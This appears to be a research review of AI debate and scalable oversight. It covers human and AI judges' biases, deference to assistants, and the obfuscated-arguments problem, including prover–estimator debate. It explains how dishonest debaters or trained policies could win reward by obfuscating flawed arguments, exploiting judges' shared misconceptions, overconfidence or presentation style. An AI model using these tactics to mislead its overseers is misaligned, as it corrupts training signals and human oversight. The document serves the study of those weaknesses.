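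A more decisive experiment on the critic would start from DeepMind's set-up and split one training run in two when the critic stops improving. The critic would keep learning in one branch and stay fixed in the other, while the policy kept training in both. If accuracy fell only in the branch with the fixed critic, the policy would have found errors that a fixed critic misses and a learning critic catches. If accuracy held up in both, developers could train the critic once and avoid much of the cost and instability of training it alongside the policy.

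## Human judges: prior beliefs and reliance on the assistant

The judges in the training experiments were AI models. Human judges bring their own beliefs about the subject and their own ideas about how far to trust an AI. An AI assistant can show them errors they would have missed, but it can also lead them to adopt its opinion. Their grades then no longer guard against work that fools the assistant.

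In an early sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) scored the answers of non-experts using an assistant against experts' answers. People who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggest that people may have gained simply by answering when they knew and copying the model when they didn't. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, which fits this explanation, though harder questions may just have led to longer conversations.

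That strategy can work well without any skill at judging the model's claims. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 percent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model gets 60 percent right whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores 55 percent. If they copy the model whenever they don't know, they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76 percent, more than either scores alone. But on the questions where they copied, they accepted all of the model's wrong answers. The benefit also shrinks as models learn what the raters know.

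### Prior beliefs before a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded what people believed before they read anything. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For supersonic aircraft, the specific statements were about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them before losing interest.

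Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned answer, and chose again. The study divided its 507 participants among five experiments, so the main comparison uses much smaller groups. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
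| Debate (92 people) | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

Debate changed the minds of 35 percent of the people who had been wrong and 11 percent of those who had been right, so people weren't just switching at random. Consultancy changed minds at about the same rate in both groups, 41 and 44 percent respectively. It also raised average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did, but did not improve accuracy.

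The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy is uncertain. With 92 people, the 95 percent interval around 57.6 percent runs from roughly 47 to 68 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group. The nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance in samples of this size.

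Models were less consistent judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent (not quite significant), and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had less to add. Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a true or false general belief. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate slightly strengthened whichever belief it had been given, so the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out.

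### What a judge with 58 percent accuracy rewards

Every debate had one true side and one false side, so a judge who is right 57.6 percent of the time gives the win to the false side 42.4 percent of the time. If the reward for a win is 1, arguing for the truth earns only 0.15 more on average. If the judge accepts work built to convince at the false side's success rate, g, and accepts failed honest attempts at the same rate, then the reward edge of work built to convince over honest work is −0.15p, where p is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. Honest work therefore earns slightly more on average, but hardly any more on problems that the policy rarely solves.

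If the judges' errors were independent, a developer could fix this by collecting more grades, since the majority of 101 such judges would be right about 94 percent of the time. But people who share a misconception make the same errors. Among the 45 people in the debate group who started with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20 percent to only 44.4 percent. If all the raters were like them, the false answer would earn 0.556 and the true one 0.444. The false answer would then have an edge of +0.11, even for a policy that could always find the truth. Adding raters of the same kind would make the false answer win more reliably.

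The group of 45 is too small to establish that the false side has the advantage, but the example shows why an average accuracy above 50 percent is not enough. A policy could gain reward by agreeing with common misconceptions, and training would reinforce this even if the policy had no information about any particular rater's beliefs.

### When a single adviser is wrong

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people had stronger opinions. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. In 448 debates and 448 consultancies, the judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. The AI advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

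Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for when the consultant was right and when it was wrong, so readers can work out how often judges accepted each side's case.

| | Accepted the true case | Accepted the false case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
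| Debate | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

Debate made it harder for both sides to win, but much harder for the side that was wrong. This is some of the most direct evidence from human judges that an opponent can reduce the reward for work designed to persuade. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49 percent of the time when a mistaken consultant contradicted them.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the advantage for sceptics was not significant. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The larger advantage among mainstream judges came from consultancy, which lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points but raised the sceptics' by five.

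The sources may help explain why these judges ended up more accurate than those in the study by Carro and colleagues, where the debaters had no sources. In an earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, debate also helped when the debaters could quote a passage hidden from the judge. But each of Rahman's judges took part in about fifteen sessions, so the 896 sessions provide less independent information than sessions with 896 different judges would. The advisers also argued for assigned answers and were not trained to win.

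*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 human judges in which changing one side's presentation shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Training could therefore teach debaters to rely on style.

### Deferring to an assistant

Assigned consultants are wrong half the time, so people have good reason to doubt them. An ordinary assistant is usually right, which makes it harder to know when to disagree. Recchia and colleagues told participants that their assistant was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and tested them on two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

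In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, talked with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by always accepting the model's answer.

Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group moved less towards the model's answer and was more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, and the finding about the model's errors came from an unplanned analysis. That finding still resembles what happened in Kenton and colleagues' open debates, where AI judges became better at rejecting a model's wrong choices.

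People did sometimes catch the model's mistakes. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which the participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions works less well against a model that is consistently wrong, and rewarding a policy for convincing people could make it more consistent.

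The second study gave people far more time. In the main comparison, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and spent about twenty minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check the answer. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it and 75 percent for GPT-4.

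Experts had confirmed that, whenever the model was wrong, at least one question on its list was likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, but the list did not improve people's verdicts. Both groups were more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A developer who took a rater's confidence as a sign of careful checking would have given those wrong answers more weight.

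### Evidence, verdicts and explanations

What the assistant shows people can affect their judgments. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. Raters judged whether sentences from an AI model's answers were accurate, and could search online. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, while individual raters averaged 75.1 percent.

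The researchers ran the AI fact-checker fifty times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They sent the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence to unaided human raters. On these sentences, the fact-checker was right 60.5 percent of the time, and the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent.

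They then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how individual raters did on the 280 sentences compared with unaided raters.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better (71.3% → 79.3%) | No clear change (61.5% → 64.0%) |
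| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quotations with search results significantly improved accuracy overall, to 73.3 percent. The full explanation helped most when the AI was right, but because it made people agree with the AI in general, they lost that benefit when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing explanations prevented this over-reliance but did not measurably help them.

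These figures do not measure g directly, because the fact-checker's errors include rejecting true sentences as well as accepting false ones. Both kinds of error could harm training, and people who saw the full explanation copied more of these errors.

Another weakness of this division of labour is that people never see the errors the AI makes confidently. The fact-checker made about 236 errors, with about 111 among the 280 uncertain sentences that went to people and about 125 among the sentences it was confident about. If a developer used this system to supply rewards, a policy could earn reward for false claims that the fact-checker confidently accepted, however good the human raters were.

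### The corrections that people stop making

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found the same difficulty with a different kind of help. On 122 questions the AI was unsure about, showing people its two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong. The smaller increase could not be distinguished from chance.

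A larger follow-up by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had more worrying results. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that included spotting deception and recognising unsafe plans. Groups of three unaided raters were right on 62.5 percent of the items, and Claude Sonnet on 65.3 percent. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of items, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have been right on 78 percent.

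The researchers tried two forms of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave up to three answers in random order, with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Assistance | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
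| Divided tasks with Gemini | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

With Gemini's help people became more accurate overall, yet they corrected far fewer of its errors. Gemini was right on about 63.4 percent of the items, so the overall change was

0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 ≈ 7.3 − 5.3 = +2.0 points.

The first term is people's agreement with right answers that Gemini could have given by itself. The second is the loss of corrections that only people could have made. People failed to recognise 10.3 percent of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents as unsafe without help, compared with 18.8 percent with Sonnet's help and 15.1 percent with Gemini's. If their verdicts set the reward, using either assistant would lead to more unsafe plans being rewarded.

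Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish that assistance caused the changes. On two of the datasets, the models they scored could search the web but the assistants could not, so bad advice may explain part of the loss there. But when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong and one of its others was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16 percent on one about emotional intelligence. In the Gemini version, on questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96 percent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work.

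### Several judges

Combining judges' verdicts is the remedy with the most evidence, although it helps less when the judges make similar mistakes. In the fact-checking study, majority voting raised unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1 to 80.6 percent. In a later round with quotations, it raised accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences from 75.1 to 84.5 percent.

Carro and colleagues report that the accuracy of weighted voting, which gives more confident people more weight, rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Because the voting rule was the same both times, the increase measures the effect of debate on group verdicts, not the benefit of voting. The researchers formed the 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Weighted voting gave the right answer for 47 groups and a simple majority did so for 45, a difference far too small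 to prefer one rule over the other.

The groups' prior beliefs mattered much more. After debate, weighted voting gave the right answer in 86.1 percent of groups where most members had started with the true general belief, but in only 44.4 percent of groups where most had started with the false one. Discussion did not solve this, since people who talked in a chat room after reading a debate became more confident while their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63 percent.

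When seven copies of the same AI model judged a debate together, discussion did not improve their accuracy. In a panel of seven that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent after discussion. This may be because different models made different mistakes, but the researchers also gave the mixed panel varied personas, so it is unclear which change helped. For human juries, the results suggest choosing people with different beliefs and collecting their verdicts before they talk.

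### Judge training and the order of information

No study here randomly assigned judges to be trained or untrained. The closest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, whose pool of raters gained practice over several rounds. Unaided accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. That gain was larger than any form of assistance had produced for individual raters on the uncertain sentences, though it was measured on a different set. Some weaker raters may have dropped out, which would exaggerate the effect of practice.

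Practice also changed which help was useful. In the last round, quotations no longer improved accuracy, and showing the AI's full output made raters less accurate than they were without help. An aid that a developer tests on new raters could therefore make their grades less accurate once they have experience. In the earlier rounds, combining the AI with quotation-assisted raters gave the best accuracy, 91.3 percent. Combining it with practised but unaided raters later gave 90.3 percent, so some of the apparent benefit of quotations may have come from practice.

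Brief instruction seems to do less. Recchia and colleagues taught participants the questioning methods that Bowman and colleagues had thought successful, such as asking for particular facts before asking for an answer, but the participants still did worse than the model alone.

The other proposal is to show raters evidence before a verdict, or to have them commit to an answer before they see any advice. The fact-checking study supports showing evidence without a verdict, at least to inexperienced raters, but it did not test whether adding the verdict later would do harm. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether it helps to commit first. In both of Recchia's studies, people answered before seeing any advice and still moved strongly towards the model's answer. Because everyone answered first, we cannot tell from these studies whether people would otherwise have deferred even more, but answering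 first is clearly not enough by itself.

The assistant also has to quote the evidence the rater needs to judge the work. If it quotes only the subgroup result from the blood-pressure paper, the quotation is genuine but makes the misleading summary look well supported. CriticGPT's human partners could improve its critiques by deleting false complaints, but a rater with three minutes is unlikely to notice a missing quotation.

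## The obfuscated-arguments problem

Debate relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, so it works only if the opponent can find them. A debater can sometimes build a false argument whose error neither side can find, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

### Why debate could reach beyond the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training a model to debate a copy of itself. The two copies take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, an honest debater can keep questioning the false part of an argument until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. The paper treats this claim as an empirical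 one that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

Irving and colleagues supported debate with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require as they get larger. In the analogy, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. Alone, this judge can solve the class of problems called P. If a model supplies a solution to check, the judge can also settle problems in NP, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. With two debaters taking turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody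 has proved it.

Another of the paper's examples, counting the primes up to x, helps explain why debate is so powerful in theory. One debater, Alice, states the total. If her opponent Bob disputes it, she splits the range in half and states a count for each half. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must also be wrong. Bob picks a half to dispute in the next round. If x has 100 digits, about 330 rounds of halving leave a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Bob can always expose a false total this way if he picks a half with a wrong count in every round.

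But to do that, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains, which nobody can calculate for a 100-digit number. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Real models have limits, so a debater may know that a total is false without knowing which half to dispute.

### Debates between people

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports the next results. People argued for right and wrong answers to physics problems in front of human judges. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the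 debates would still be hard for them to judge.

The dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

| What went wrong | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater gave vague answers and avoided the weak parts of the argument | Both debaters state separate claims and objections, and the next round deals with one disputed claim |
| Each claim was true, but together they gave a false impression | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
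| A debater changed the meaning of an ambiguous statement later on | Cross-examination |
| A debater kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs a debater part of the score |
| Overconfident probabilities beat honest ones | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for wins |

The last problem arises because a debater who claims 99.99 percent certainty looks better than one who claims less whenever the claim turns out to be true. If the honest probability is 98 percent, the overconfident debater wins 98 times out of 100.

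In cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know what has happened in the debate since. A dishonest debater must then either settle the details of an argument in advance, which gives the opponent something definite to attack, or risk contradicting the copy. Researchers cannot copy human debaters, so they had the questions answered by a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

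Cross-examination also extended the theoretical result from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, again for debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument whose steps a person could understand, even if the whole argument was far too long to read. But the new rules did not stop dishonest debaters from building arguments whose errors nobody could find.

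Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. The debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors besides itself. A quick test shows that it does, but nobody has managed to find them. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

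If both claims were true, the number would be prime, because any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The honest debater knows one of them is false. But saying which one would reveal where the smaller factor is, and a debater who could always identify the false claim could factor the number by repeatedly splitting the range. So the honest debater can only guess, and the dishonest one can split either claim again.

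### One false step among 200

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, and then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so the opponent cannot tell which one is false without working out whether A is true. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements. Each round doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false, so after eight rounds there is one false claim among 256, and even the dishonest debater does not need to know which one it is.

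Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check five. If the judge picks the five at random, the chance of finding the false step is 2.5 percent. An honest debater who knew which step was false could raise this to 100 percent by pointing to it, but in an obfuscated argument the honest debater can't locate it any better than the judge can. The judge would have to check 100 steps to have a 50 percent chance of finding it.

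If the judge accepts an argument whenever the checked steps hold up, an obfuscated argument earns an average reward of 0.975, while a correct one earns 1. If the judge also caught every honest failure, honest attempts would have to succeed more than 97.5 percent of the time to earn more than obfuscated ones. Obfuscation would therefore earn more on most problems worth supervising.

The honest debater could truthfully tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long correct argument, because nobody can check every step of that either. In the RSA example, the honest side relies on a proof that the quick test is reliable, and the dishonest debater can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong, without saying which. The judge must either accept the objection and reject long correct arguments along with obfuscated ones, or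 ignore it and let both win.

Checking a few steps hardly helps, because nearly every step of the obfuscated argument is sound, as is every step of the correct one. The honest arguments about physics were also complex, and two of them already had about 30 parts when the debaters had worked out less than half of each. In their largest disagreement about a final claim, one side thought it roughly 100 percent likely and the other 96 percent, so the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

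An honest debater might instead persuade the judge that in this kind of argument, an opponent would find a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano think this could work for RSA-2048, because the judge may be able to see that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors, so they use the example only as an illustration. But for all the physics questions they studied, they could build obfuscated arguments with no such visible difference. In the discussion below their post, a reader suggested debating whether an argument was suspicious in this way. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but that the reasons might be hard to defend. An expert may distrust an argument because experience with similar problems suggests that the approach will get messy, and a judge can't check that feeling step by step.

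The finding greatly reduces what debate can achieve in theory. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters have only polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. This class contains roughly the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check in full, with some help from random choices. Longer arguments can still be trustworthy if they are robust, meaning that they fail only when many steps are wrong. If such an argument failed, a random check would probably find an error.

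### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring the full argument. In the simplest version of the protocol, the first model writes out every step of its work in a form a person could judge. The second model points to one step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and the first model wins if the step is correct.

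The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest model and the person. The honest model needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even if its opponent uses far more. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the work is, so a rater could give feedback on a whole contract by reading a few sentences of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for judges who sometimes disagree with themselves. In this version, the model predicts how likely a person is to answer yes at each step, and the opponent can challenge the prediction.

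Obfuscation does not work here because the opponent can check every step. The drawback is that the model has to write them all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post by the same researchers, explains that a trained model may solve a problem in a few steps by using learned shortcuts, while a version that a person can follow may be too long to produce. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes 1,000 more. The full argument has a million steps. If the opponent could dispute one of the model's own steps, and the model then justified only that step, the debate would need about 2,000.

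This shortcut brings the problem back. The model may give an answer at each of its 1,000 steps that neither side can verify, with exactly one answer wrong. The opponent would then have to examine all 1,000 justifications. The post suggests letting the opponent give the model related problems whose answers the opponent already knows. Against the argument about RSA-2048, for example, an honest debater could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask the dishonest one which range contains a factor. If the dishonest debater can only guess, the judge has reason to doubt its confident claims about RSA-2048. The researchers report that this works in some cases but not others.

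*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols with a single model and no opponent, with the same aim of limiting how much work the model and the judge must do.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the savings of a step-by-step dispute without requiring the opponent to locate an error. They first published the protocol in 2025 and corrected its main theorem in 2026. One model, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

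1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims. The estimator assigns probabilities to them, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
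4. A computer draws a set of true-or-false answers from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. If the estimator's new probabilities disagree with its earlier one, the prover gains reward for having predicted the direction of the disagreement, and loses reward for predicting the wrong direction.
5. The prover picks a subclaim where it thinks the estimator is wrong, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim.
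6. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the person's verdict, and whether the prover had predicted the direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses once the debate exposes a dishonest estimator.

This gives the honest side a precise way to claim that an error exists somewhere. For simplicity, treat the 200-step argument as a single round. The estimator can claim that the conclusion is certainly false, that each step has a 99.5 percent chance of being true, and that exactly one step is false. These claims are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. The prover then has to pick a step and claim that 99.5 percent is too high or too low. If it picks at random and claims "too low", it gains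 0.005 in 199 cases out of 200 and loses 0.995 in the other, which averages to zero. To gain anything on average, the prover would need better information than the estimator about where the error is.

The protocol has two guarantees, one for each side:

- **Completeness:** if the prover can break a true answer into subclaims that it can answer correctly, and the argument is stable in the sense explained below, it can earn a known minimum reward on average against any estimator.
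- **Soundness:** for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs more computing than the prover, but within a limit that the theorem specifies.

A prover that is always right can therefore get more reward than one that is sometimes wrong, even if the second one obfuscates. Aiming to convince then no longer has a reward edge on questions with suitable arguments. In principle, a developer could also tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked, without an answer key. This relies on the person's final judgements being correct and on training having found a good enough estimator.

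The computation required could still be very large. The theorem's limit on the estimator's size grows roughly eightfold with every extra subclaim per round, so with ten subclaims this factor alone is about a billion. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but nobody can carry out the construction it uses, because every step requires the true answers. The estimator would have to be found through training instead.

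### Stable and fragile arguments

An argument is stable if small errors about its parts cannot cause a large error about its conclusion. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 claims are all true. Someone who gives each claim a 99 percent chance of being true, and treats the claims as independent, will give the conclusion a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 37 percent. If all 100 claims are true, that person is almost right about each claim but badly wrong about the conclusion.

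The formal condition allows the errors to depend on one another. An argument is ρ-stable if every way of making each subclaim's answer wrong with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. For the 100 claims, ρ is 100. If ε is 0.01, a dishonest estimator can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which makes the conclusion certainly false. The 2025 version of the theorem used a different definition, based on the probability of a claim given the answers to other claims. Three of the paper's authors found that this caused an error in the proof and corrected it.

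Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such arguments with a vote among scientific studies. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. Removing the majority would require overturning 50 of those 200. If the 50 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25 percent chance of being among them, so overturning the conclusion with certainty requires changing each study's probability by 25 percentage points. ρ is therefore 4, and a 1 percent doubt about every study has at most a 4 percent chance of changing the conclusion.

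Stability matters because the prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of rounds in which it breaks claims down. Suppose the prover splits a conjunction of 128 claims in half, then splits one of the halves, and so on until one claim is left. This takes seven rounds, each with a ρ of 2, so the guaranteed reward is 1/2⁸, or 1/256. Checking one of the 128 claims at random would find a single false one 1/128 of the time, so the protocol gains nothing over random checks.

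Now suppose that each claim rests on ten subclaims, all true, and would still hold if any six of them were. At least five would have to be false to overturn the claim, so ρ is again 2. Three rounds are enough to reach 1,000 final claims, and the guaranteed reward is 1/2⁴, or 1/16. A model can learn much more easily from a difference of this size than from one that appears once in a thousand debates.

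The protocol is therefore most useful for conclusions with several lines of support and least useful for long chains in which every link has to hold. If the prover has only a fragile argument for a true answer, it loses on average, because the protocol cannot distinguish this argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but it means that honest work on some problems earns no reward. Many mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense. The researchers suggest checking the mathematical parts by computer in Lean and using prover–estimator debate for the rest, as part of a wider safety case.

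### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover–estimator debate, using questions from QuALITY, a reading test used in many earlier debate experiments. Each debate began with a claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator both started from the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and the estimator had access to the passage. Larger commercial models, instead of a human judge, decided whether the final claims were true.

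They updated the estimator after every batch of debates so that its probabilities would match those verdicts, and updated the prover with reinforcement learning after every fifth batch. This follows the recommendation to let the estimator adapt to the prover before the prover changes again. After up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy was still around 60 percent and its probabilities had not reliably improved. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour had hardly changed.

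Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest trained for only 120 rounds, which took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and its second had little to do with the first. The estimator gave a probability close to 50 percent every time. Several of the theory's assumptions failed at once, because the subclaims did not support the claims above them, the estimator's probabilities were poor, and the larger models' verdicts were noisy.

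Guan and Hou conclude that models cannot learn from the theory's rewards through ordinary training, and they argue that the cause is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment cannot establish that the cause is structural, because models that struggle to write relevant subclaims would probably fail under any version of the protocol. The researchers list small models, shallow debates and limited computing among their limitations, and say that their results do not refute the framework. They also did not measure obfuscation. Since the prover barely learned anything, the experiment could not show whether a prover that did learn would obfuscate, or whether the estimator would stop it.

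### The judge's time and the judge's mistakes

A separate line of theory asks how much of a debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits, or single yes-or-no values, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. In one protocol, the first debater writes out the result of every small operation in a calculation, and the second points to one that is wrong. The judge reads which operation the second debater has chosen, then checks its result against its two inputs. This takes at most

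log₂(number of operations) + 3

bits. A calculation with a million operations needs about 23, and one with a trillion needs about 43. The researchers call this method cross-examination too, although nobody questions a saved copy of a debater.

They prove that for every problem debate can solve efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. For a question of a million bits, they estimate that the judge must read around 20. The judge's reading time is therefore unlikely to limit debate in theory. But the result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the second debater can always find the faulty operation. The researchers leave open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited, which is when obfuscated arguments arise.

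Most of this theory also assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides, but during training they have to work this out from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects learning. In its setup, one debater proposes an answer to each new question, both argue, and they see only the judge's verdict, not the true answer.

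The researchers find that scoring the second debater on its worst-case performance is not enough. In the worst case, the first debater always has a correct answer and an irrefutable argument, so the second debater loses whatever it says, and every strategy counts as equally good, even raising only objections that fail. In an example the researchers constructed, this left a one-in-four chance that the first debater would win with a false answer in the first round and then repeat it forever. The problem disappeared when they stopped counting losses that no second debater could have avoided. The first debater then gave at most 1.5 wrong answers on average, however long training lasted.

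In another example, opponents made mistakes in up to half of the rounds even with this better scoring, while debaters who cooperated to learn the right answers made at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training models to cooperate deserves more attention. But the result does not provide a practical alternative to debate, because the cooperative debaters share the goal of making few mistakes, which a developer cannot reward directly without knowing the true answers. Models that share a reward for convincing the judge might cooperate to mislead the judge.

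The researchers also consider a judge who is sometimes wrong. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees an answer after each attempt, and its error rate can approach the error rate of those answers. In learning from debate, a few wrong verdicts can do much more damage. On some problems where the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. So even a debate protocol that solved obfuscation could train a poor policy if the person who settles the final claims was occasionally wrong.

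### Have trained models learned to obfuscate?

The evidence for obfuscated arguments comes from proofs and from debates between people. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments, but did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. A comment on their post suggested that models might be better at this strategy than people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training could lead to the strategy in some settings, because it emerged naturally in human debates.

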